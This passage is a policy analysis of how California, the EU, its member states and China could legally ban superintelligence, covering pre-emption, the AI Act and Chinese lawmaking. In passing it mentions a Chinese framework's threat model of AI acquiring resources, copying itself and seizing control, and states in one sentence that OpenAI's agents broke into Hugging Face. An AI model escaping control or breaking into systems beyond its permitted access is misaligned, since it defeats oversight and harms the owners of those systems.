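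The greater danger to a state ban is a bargain in which Democrats get federal safety rules and Republicans get pre-emption of state laws. The most relevant text is the draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward in June 2026. There is no sign that it has advanced since. But a Democratic majority that wants any federal AI law before 2029 needs Trump's signature or many Republican votes, and pre-emption is one of the few things it could offer in return.

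Trump has also tried to stop state AI laws on his own. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he called for a single national policy on AI, told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Senate Bill 53 took effect three weeks after this one. The Justice Department would almost certainly sue over a state ban on superintelligence, but it would have to persuade a court that the ban was unconstitutional or conflicted with a federal law.

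Anyone challenging a state ban in court would most likely argue that it interferes with interstate commerce. Even when Congress hasn't legislated, the Constitution stops states from discriminating against businesses in other states, and courts can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI, has argued that some state AI laws could fail this test.

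A California ban on developing superintelligence within the state should survive a Commerce Clause challenge. It would treat local and outside companies alike, and most of the cost would fall on California companies. States also have wide powers to forbid dangerous activities on their territory. However, a state cannot directly regulate the federal government, so the ban would not stop a project at Lawrence Livermore, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in California.

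Developers could also argue that computer code is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the federal government for the right to publish encryption software, and courts in California agreed that source code could be protected speech. Later courts have generally protected what code expresses but let governments regulate what it does. A ban on developing superintelligence would probably survive because it would mainly regulate what code does. A ban on publishing research papers or a model's code would be much harder to defend in court.

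Free-speech law may be an even bigger problem for the transparency rules that states prefer, because those rules force companies to speak. xAI made a compelled-speech argument, among others, when it sued in December 2025 over a California law that requires developers to describe their training data.

Wiblin expects companies to bring claims about speech and interstate reach against the November recommendations too, and to argue that emergency shutdowns deny them due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the state's action. A criminal ban would raise a further due process question, because people must be able to tell clearly what a criminal law forbids. A ban on "AI that exceeds humans in most domains" might fail that test, while a limit on computing power for automated research probably wouldn't.

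### Whether the companies would leave

Much of the industry's computing is already outside California. OpenAI uses a huge data centre in Abilene, Texas, and xAI trains its models in Memphis, Tennessee. California has many of the researchers, so a ban would have to cover people who direct training runs from San Francisco as well as the computers that carry them out. A company could then move those people. Wiblin is probably right that no large laboratory could move all its researchers within months, but one could do so over two or three years, especially since Texas would welcome them. An initiative would give companies two years' warning.

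California could try to use its market to restrict AI research done elsewhere. According to the Governor of California (2025), the state would have the world's fourth-largest economy if it were counted as a country. In 2018 Californians approved an initiative that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the pork they eat comes from other states. Pork producers sued, and in 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court let the law stand. California could similarly ban the sale of any model built through automated AI research, wherever the work took place.

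A California sales rule would work less well for superintelligence than for pork. A farmer has to sell the meat, but a company could keep its most dangerous system on its own computers in Texas and go on selling Californians an older model that complied with the law. California could close that gap by barring sales by any company developing superintelligence elsewhere. But that would punish work in Texas unrelated to the product on sale, and courts would be much more likely to strike it down. A sales rule would give companies a strong reason to follow California's standards in the models they sell, but it wouldn't stop them from building superintelligence in another state.

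### The data-centre votes

In November, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, and nearly always chose restrictions. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that by the next morning 33 of 45 measures had passed, six more were ahead, one had lost, and five places had reported nothing. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* later counted 41 measures, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The figure of 46 out of 47 that Giella gives for November matches Ballotpedia's count for all of 2026, which Chen reports in *Election results 2026*.

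These votes were about data centres. In Ohio, which had the most measures, people had the usual local complaints, such as electricity bills and noise, and also objected to official secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that one organiser there said she didn't oppose AI in general. Some towns banned data centres altogether, but many measures applied only to those above 25 megawatts or for a limited time, such as 180 days. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes rightly argues that treating these voters as supporters of a ban on superintelligence misrepresents them.

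The best evidence on the other side is an NBC exit poll, reported by Engadget, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the figure combines two issues and doesn't show what law those voters wanted.

The campaigns could still help a ban indirectly, because they have taught thousands of people how to draft a measure, gather signatures and beat a well-funded industry. Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment on the state's 2027 ballot that would prohibit data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. The vote would be the first statewide one on restricting computing capacity, which is one of the precursors in the British bill. But the amendment would also block large data centres built for other purposes, such as streaming films, and an AI laboratory in Columbus could still train its models on computers in Indiana.

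## The European Union and what its members may ban on their own

A member of the European Union is in a worse position to ban superintelligence than an American state. Congress might never override a state's ban, but the EU already has a law that limits what its members can ban. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member countries, and one of its purposes is to stop them from making separate rules. A member probably couldn't ban companies from selling a superintelligent system, but it might be able to ban the research that leads to one. The EU could ban both, though none of its institutions has proposed doing so.

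### What the AI Act leaves to national parliaments

The first obstacle to a national ban is the first recital of the EU's AI Act, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the Act prevents members from "imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it explicitly authorises them. The Act authorises very few restrictions. Members may adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in the street, and may give workers more protection when employers use AI, but no article lets them ban a system for being too capable.

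Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU prohibits, including social scoring, manipulation that causes serious harm, and building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. Superintelligence is not on the list, and a member state can't add it.

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, which covers every frontier model. A national regulator therefore can't investigate OpenAI under that chapter. But the Commission's power covers only the duties in the chapter, so Article 88 would not by itself stop a national parliament from making other conduct a crime.

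Italy has been cautious about testing these limits. In September 2025 it passed the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU, which made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. Under one of its clauses, the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act.

### Where a national ban might fit

The EU treaties let members depart from common market rules in some cases, but a ban on superintelligence fits those exceptions poorly. Under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the main legal basis of the AI Act, a country can ask to keep a stricter law that it already had, but no member had banned superintelligence by 2024. A country that wants a new law must produce new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace, and must show that the problem is specific to that country. A ban on superintelligence fails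 the last condition because superintelligence would threaten every country. The test is strict in practice. When the province of Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops, the Commission rejected the ban because the province hadn't shown a problem specific to its own farmland, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2007.

National security is a better argument. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the "sole responsibility" of each member, and Article 2 of the AI Act leaves members' powers over it intact. The British draft defines superintelligence by its danger to national security, so a government that copied the definition could argue that it was using a power the EU had never taken away.

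The Court of Justice would probably still review such a law. In 2020 it ruled on British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or hand it over to the authorities. The governments argued that national security put these laws outside EU law. The Court disagreed, because the laws imposed duties on private companies and did not just govern the state's own agencies. A ban on superintelligence would also mainly bind private companies. The government would then have to show that the ban was proportionate, and it might succeed, especially if its own experts had given it a warning like the one AISI gave Burnham.

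Members are most likely to be able to ban research on their own. Article 2 excludes from the Act any research, testing or development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Since the Act doesn't regulate this work, it probably doesn't stop members from regulating it. The word "development" in the recital suggests otherwise, but recitals only help courts to interpret the articles and can't override them. Members' criminal laws on research already differ widely. Germany punishes scientists who create human embryos for research, while Belgium and Sweden allow it.

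A research ban would also apply before a superintelligence exists, whereas a ban on sales would do little once somebody has built one. A developer would object that it trains models in order to sell them, so a ban on training amounts to a ban on the product. It could also rely on its treaty right to do business throughout the EU, which a government may restrict for public security only as far as necessary. No court has decided these questions. A short law against trying to build superintelligence on national territory would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. A full copy of the British draft would be less likely to survive, because its safety rules for developers overlap with duties that the Act already imposes on general-purpose models.

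A member would also have to announce its plans. A 2015 directive requires governments to send the Commission drafts of technical rules on products and online services and wait at least three months before adopting them. The wait can extend to a year if the Commission says it will propose EU legislation on the same subject. Governments can skip the wait in a sudden public safety emergency. A ban limited to research might fall outside the directive, but if a government wrongly assumed that and didn't send its draft, courts wouldn't enforce the ban. So an EU country trying to be first would probably publish its draft months in advance, and a country outside the EU could pass a ban before it.

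A parliament willing to defy EU law could pass a ban and let others challenge it. The Commission often takes years to bring a member before the Court, although a company could ask a national judge to set the law aside much sooner. A country might therefore be the first to ban superintelligence and have its ban set aside a year later.

### The ChatGPT order and the crop opt-out

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there almost immediately. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI published more information about how it uses data, added an age check and let people object to the use of their data for training.

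This is weaker evidence for a national ban than it looks, because the authority was using a power the EU had given it to enforce EU data protection law. It could block ChatGPT for Italian users until OpenAI handled their data lawfully, but it could not stop OpenAI from building a more capable model in California.

The EU's treatment of genetically modified crops is a closer precedent. Members had argued for years over whether to allow them, and in 2015 the EU changed its law so that each country could ban growing them on its own territory, even if the EU had approved the crop. Governments could give reasons such as land use or public policy and did not have to prove the crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions used the opt-out within months.

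A similar clause in the AI Act would provide the explicit authorisation that the first recital requires, so countries could ban superintelligence without persuading the others to join them. The weakness is that a laboratory in Vienna, unlike a field of crops, could move to Munich and keep the same customers.

### Banning superintelligence across the Union

Unlike Sobel and Casar, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) can't introduce such a law, because only the Commission can formally propose an EU law of this kind. Parliament can ask for a proposal, and so can a million citizens from at least seven countries, but the Commission may decline. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether the prohibitions in Article 5 need changing, which provides a regular occasion to ask.

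Adding superintelligence to the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act wouldn't stop a company from building it. Article 5 covers only putting a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and Article 2 excludes research. Legislators would have to ban development as well and change Article 2 to match. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Prison sentences would need a separate law, which each member would have to write into its criminal code.

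The EU can add a prohibition quickly, as it did with the Digital Omnibus, a package that simplified and delayed parts of the AI Act. The Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Soon afterwards, users of Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, began making fake nude pictures of real women and children. In response, MEPs added a ban on AI services that "undress" people without their consent. Parliament approved its version of the package by 569 votes to 45, Watson's *L'UE vers l'interdiction de la création de «deepfakes» sexuels* reported, and member governments backed a similar ban the same month. The final vote was 423 to 57, according to Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială care „dezbracă” oamenii fără consimțământul lor*, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

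MEPs could add a ban on superintelligence the next time the Commission reopens the Act, just as they added the ban on undressing services. It would probably be harder to pass, because superintelligence has no victims yet and powerful companies want to build it, whereas the undressing services had obvious victims and hardly any defenders.

EU laws vary enormously in how long they take.

| Law | Commission's proposal | In force | Time taken |
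|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Opt-out for genetically modified crops | July 2010 | April 2015 | 4 years 9 months |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| Delay to company sustainability reporting | February 2025 | April 2025 | 7 weeks |

The two fast laws mostly gave companies more time to comply, which is easier to agree on than a new restriction. If the Commission proposed a ban in January 2027 and the ban moved as fast as the Omnibus, it would be in force by September 2027. At the pace of the AI Act, it would take until April 2030. A short but disputed amendment might take about two years and come into force around the end of 2028, close to the earliest dates for a ban by California's voters or a new American president.

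No single government could veto an amendment to the Act that banned superintelligence. It would need a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany have about a third of that population, so they could block the amendment with two other countries, even small ones, if the four together had more than 35%.

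### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission can already keep a dangerous model off the European market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the strictest of which apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, which is also the reported threshold for the pause in the Sanders bill. Under the Act, a developer that crosses the threshold can continue its work but has to test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

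The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to make it safer. Under Article 93, it can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has begun to use the first of these powers. She said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also told them how an outside evaluation should work. She admitted that the models had become so advanced that judging them was increasingly difficult.

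If the Commission had evidence that a new model could escape human control, it could probably keep the model off the EU market, which has about 450 million people, without any new law. But it could not ban a whole class of systems in advance or stop a company from training such a system in Texas. It would also have difficulty regulating a model that a company kept for its own research, because the rules on general-purpose models apply to models placed on the EU market. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the United States has a similar gap.

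The EU comes closest to restricting development in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and loss of control is one of the risks they must consider. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI signed it, while Meta refused. On a strict reading, a company would have to stop developing a model if it couldn't show that it could control it. But signing is voluntary, and each company proposes its own standard for acceptable risk.

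### How far European politicians would go

No EU government or political group in the European Parliament appears to have called for a ban on superintelligence. But many European politicians want AI development to slow down, including the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In her annual speech to Parliament on 16 September 2026, she said the heads of leading AI companies had told the EU it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She argued that governments should be as clear about the danger as the developers were.

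Her proposals were mild. According to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), she offered to invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down. She also offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, and promised more computing power for Europe. MEPs gave her speech a mixed response, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). That is a fair objection to a European slowdown, but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence, because the EU has less to lose from a ban when most leading developers are elsewhere.

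Virkkunen also takes loss of control seriously. Cakirtekin (2026) reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* that the EU considers it one of the most serious security risks. Virkkunen's response is to enforce the AI Act, seek global rules and build European models faster. The Commission's scientific and ethical advisers went a little further in November. They wrote in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that safety should be an absolute condition for developing AI. They recommended stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous systems, but not a prohibition.

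The United States would object even to that. Its ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said in September that Washington would not let Europe regulate American companies in a way that kept them from outpacing China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

Parliament has been interested in powerful AI for years but has not wanted to ban it. When campaigners called for a six-month pause in 2023, a group of Members of the European Parliament (2023) replied that they shared some of the concerns but disagreed with the "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT, and the AI Act later included some. Euronews (2025) reported that two influential MEPs, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, signed an international call for "red lines" on AI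 in September 2025. Its supporters wanted governments to agree on global limits by the end of 2026, a deadline governments are about to miss.

Parliament has since voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that asks for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. That model is encouraging for supporters of a ban because the non-proliferation treaty forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons. But the resolution is not binding and mainly concerns the use of AI in elections and public administration. PauseAI has also asked MEPs directly for a pause on superintelligence. Its *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes one MEP, Ondřej Kolář, warning that "something terrible might happen" without limits on the pace of development.

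Some of the people in Brussels who most want to regulate AI companies don't believe in superintelligence. The EUobserver opinion article *Von der Leyen caught in AI hype trap* describes asking the Commission for evidence behind von der Leyen's claim that AI would soon approach human reasoning. The reply took more than four months and cited essays and books by the heads of AI companies. The article argues that talk of superintelligence helps those companies and distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Such critics would be natural allies against the industry, but they may think a ban on superintelligence would give the industry more free publicity.

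#### France and the Netherlands

A French ban would matter more than most, because Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models, is based in Paris, but it seems unlikely. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, partly to protect Mistral and its German competitor Aleph Alpha. Mistral would have trouble arguing that a narrow ban harmed it, since its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed the idea of human-level AI as close to a religious belief. It could more easily object to a law that also covered precursors like those in the British draft, because it wants models that can program and do research.

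René Pilato, a deputy from the left-wing opposition party La France insoumise, introduced the main recent French proposal in September. His bill borrows principles from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot to harm humanity. *Pour encadrer l'IA, La France insoumise convoque Isaac Asimov* (Oury, 2026) explains that the bill would create a national AI authority and that its stated concerns include false information and emotional manipulation. The bill does not appear to ban superintelligence, and many of its rules for AI systems would probably conflict with the AI Act.

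In the Netherlands, Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, asked parliament to consider new AI rules. Some colleagues joked about the prime minister's use of AI to write social media posts, but the Christian Democrat leader, Henri Bontenbal, backed a serious debate and a safety institute, possibly shared with Germany and France, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI*. A large majority later supported the two parties' motion to ban generative AI for primary school pupils, Nieuws.nl's *Kamer wil generatieve AI verbieden voor basisschoolleerlingen* reported. The Dutch government can decide what children use in class without harming the business of Mistral or of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines that became one of Mistral's main investors in 2025.

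#### Germany

German politicians have come closer to discussing a ban. In a parliamentary debate in September, Karl Lauterbach, a former health minister whose Social Democrats are in government, called for slower development of new models. He expected AI to do most AI development within two years. Tobias Ebenberger, of the far-right AfD, said nobody could want a superintelligence that had slipped out of control, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. The Christian Democrats' speaker, Thomas Jarzombek, wanted global safety standards but put more weight on making it easier to found AI companies.

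On 13 November the Bundestag debated a motion from the Greens on powerful AI and sent it to committee. In it, the Greens ask the government for binding safety requirements for systems that improve themselves or other AI, ways to shut them down in an emergency, and liability for company executives, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). The Greens are in opposition, and even if it passed, the motion would only instruct the government to act, not create a law.

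The same parties want Germany to have more powerful AI of its own. Lauterbach warned of "brutal" dependence on others if Germany didn't catch up. In July the Greens asked for at least €100 billion of European investment in AI after a block on the most capable American models, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Grüne fordern 100 Milliarden Euro für KI-Investitionen* (2026). The AfD wants a German-led European AI project modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten* (2026). A country could build its own chatbots and medical systems and still ban superintelligence, but politicians who fear falling behind will be reluctant to give up any research that competitors can continue.

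For this reason, Europe seems more likely to restrict recursive self-improvement than to ban superintelligence. Von der Leyen, Lauterbach and the German Greens all single out recursive self-improvement as a danger, and hardly any European company would have to stop what it is doing now. The Commission could propose the restriction as an amendment to the AI Act, which would also have to change the Act's exclusion for research, as a full ban would. Like the narrower laws that Burnham could adopt and Casar has suggested, the restriction would fall short of a ban on superintelligence.

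## China's ability to impose a ban quickly

China could ban superintelligence faster than any other country with frontier AI companies. Its leaders don't need opposition votes or the kind of agreement among member governments that the EU needs, and no Chinese court would strike down a ban. But China's leaders have given no sign of wanting one. Xi Jinping often says that AI must stay under human control, but he also relies on it for economic growth and wants China to catch up with the United States.

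### From a Party directive to a criminal law

China could impose a ban fastest through a directive from the Communist Party, which controls the ministries, the courts and the army. On 24 July 2021, the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, published an order that banned companies from tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects for profit. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people that year. A similar directive could halt work on superintelligence within days. The Party could also keep the directive secret, but then it would set no precedent for other countries and nobody abroad could count it as a law.

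A joint notice by several ministries takes weeks or months. Each ministry then instructs its own inspectors. Together, the ministries can close businesses, freeze bank accounts and cut off electricity, but they can't create a new crime. A State Council regulation, signed by the premier, has more authority than a notice and can set heavier fines. It often takes a year or more, because the ministries negotiate over it and usually publish a draft for comment.

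Only the National People's Congress (China's legislature) and its Standing Committee can make something a crime. The Standing Committee meets about every two months and normally reads a bill three times, so a new law takes at least four months and usually much longer. But the committee can skip these steps. On 24 February 2020, a month after the lockdown of Wuhan, it banned eating wild land animals in a short decision that took effect the same day. If the leadership had already agreed, the committee could ban superintelligence the same way. The ban would be public and apply nationwide, including to companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

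### The controls already in force

China began regulating chatbots before the EU passed its AI Act. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must usually pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Much of the assessment tests whether the model gives politically acceptable answers. The rules exempt models that the public in China can't use, so they don't restrict what a company trains for its own research.

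The newest controls cover human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. CAC published a draft in December 2025, and the rules took effect less than seven months later, on 15 July 2026. The draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. The rules govern how a service treats its users and don't limit how capable its underlying model may become.

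Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that CAC has not rushed to write more binding rules since those on generative AI, and prefers to publish guidance every year. CAC still writes binding rules when it sees a problem, as it did for human-like services. China also has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council first put one on its annual legislative plan in 2023, and in May 2026 Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up the work, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The government can pass a ban in a day, so the more than three years it has spent on a general law suggest that something other than capacity is holding it back.

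### How fast cryptocurrency mining stopped

Bitcoin miners compete to earn new coins by solving puzzles with computers. Chinese planners proposed closing the industry in 2019, then dropped the idea. On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee announced a crackdown, and within a month provinces such as Sichuan had ordered mines to shut. The national notices came only on 24 September, when groups of ministries and other agencies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal and ordered an end to mining.

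Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School estimate miners' locations using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computers and share the rewards. The table shows China's recorded share of the world's bitcoin mining, with the monthly figures for 2021 as The Cryptonomist reported them.

| Date | China's recorded share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| Start of 2021 | 53% |
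| March 2021 | 49% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 to January 2022 | 21% |

China's recorded share of bitcoin mining fell from 44% to zero in two months. The crackdown can't explain the whole decline since 2019, because China's share was already dropping sharply before June (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). But the computing power of the entire bitcoin network fell by 38% in June, roughly China's share before the crackdown, so most Chinese miners really did switch off. The network recovered some of the loss in July and August, probably because miners had moved machines abroad.

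The recorded share of zero was misleading, though, because some miners carried on in secret, as PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid* described. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported a sudden rise in covert mining, which had made China the second-largest mining country again, behind the United States. China's recorded share returned to about half its May 2021 level within months, although some of that mining may never have stopped, since miners can disguise where their computers are.

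A ban on training frontier AI would probably hold better than the mining ban. Miners can spread their machines among farmhouses and small dams, but a frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together, a lot of electricity and a team of specialists whom the authorities could easily identify. However, mining machines can only mine, while chips that could train a superintelligence also run ordinary chatbots, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The leadership also saw mining as a waste of electricity and a financial risk, so it gave up little by closing the industry.

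### Two years to change the criminal law

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Within days, the science ministry ordered his team to stop. Ministry rules had forbidden such work since 2003, but it wasn't a specific crime, so in December 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

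On 26 December 2020, 25 months after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. The change took effect on 1 March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A State Council regulation on new medical techniques took far longer, with the health ministry publishing a draft in February 2019 and the final version coming into force in May 2026.

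Legislators had little reason to hurry once the ministry had stopped the work. A ban on superintelligence could easily follow the same pattern, with an immediate order to a few companies and a criminal law years later. The gene-editing law also prohibits only the last step, implanting edited embryos, so scientists can still edit them in the laboratory. Beijing might likewise forbid running an AI system that people can't control but allow most of the research that leads to one. That would be much weaker than the British draft, which restricts the precursors.

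### What officials and scientists say about loss of control

China's main official document on AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a set of voluntary guidelines from TC260, a national standards committee. It has no legal force and bans nothing. Version 1.0 (TC260, September 2024) already included the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, released a year later, shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework's core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, an aim he connected with humanity's long-term survival.

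Xi (2026) used similar language in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, collects this and other statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one of them, from 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI chose the most encouraging statements it could find, and none of the officials it quotes asked for a ban.

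Some of China's leading scientists have asked for a ban. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the October 2025 letter, as did Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Officials would find it hard to dismiss Yao as an outsider, because Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work and Yao helps to lead China's AI safety institute. MIRI reports that Yi Zeng, another of the institute's leaders, told an April 2026 panel with Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Beijing could cite these scientists if it decided on a ban. But they can't campaign for one as ControlAI does in Britain, because the Party doesn't tolerate organised pressure on the government.

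Officials have been much less receptive to proposals to slow down. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The think tank published this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its view may have changed.

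The most recent evidence comes from a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's November essay. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who runs a state-backed AI strategy institute, thought that evidence and the market should set the pace. But according to Free Press Journal, Gao also said that restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such systems are close to the British bill's definition of superintelligence. Gao may have had only testing rules in mind, but a ban limited to such systems would fit his remarks better than a pause on frontier models.

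### Why China keeps building

China's national AI plan of 2017 called for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council expanded in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, government and daily life, and to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 90% of the target areas by 2030. In his July speech, Xi valued the core industries of the "smart economy" at more than a trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. A narrow ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop factories and hospitals from using AI, but some companies want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that it was the ultimate goal.

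Chinese companies also publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. Xi encourages open source, partly because it wins users in countries that can't afford American services. A ban on superintelligence could still allow today's models, but a ban that also covered precursors would force companies to stop publishing models with forbidden capabilities. The government couldn't recall copies that people abroad had already downloaded.

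Rivalry with the United States is the biggest obstacle. American restrictions have kept China from buying some of the most advanced chips, and in his speech Xi objected to "overstretching" national security, Fortune (2026) reported. On 16 November the United States added rules against remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that such curbs only push the country towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing believes Washington uses safety as an excuse to hold China back, it will see an American proposal for a ban as another attempt to do so.

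### The dialogue with the United States

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open the first US-China talks on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and sets the next exchange for November. Beijing said it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The American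 name doesn't mean that either side has begun to discuss banning superintelligence.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the 19 November meeting, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI risks. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

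That appears to be the only result by early December, and it exists only in Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. This promise goes further than the one Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither limits how capable a company's AI may become. Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Gong Ke said the two governments still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, so they are a long way from agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

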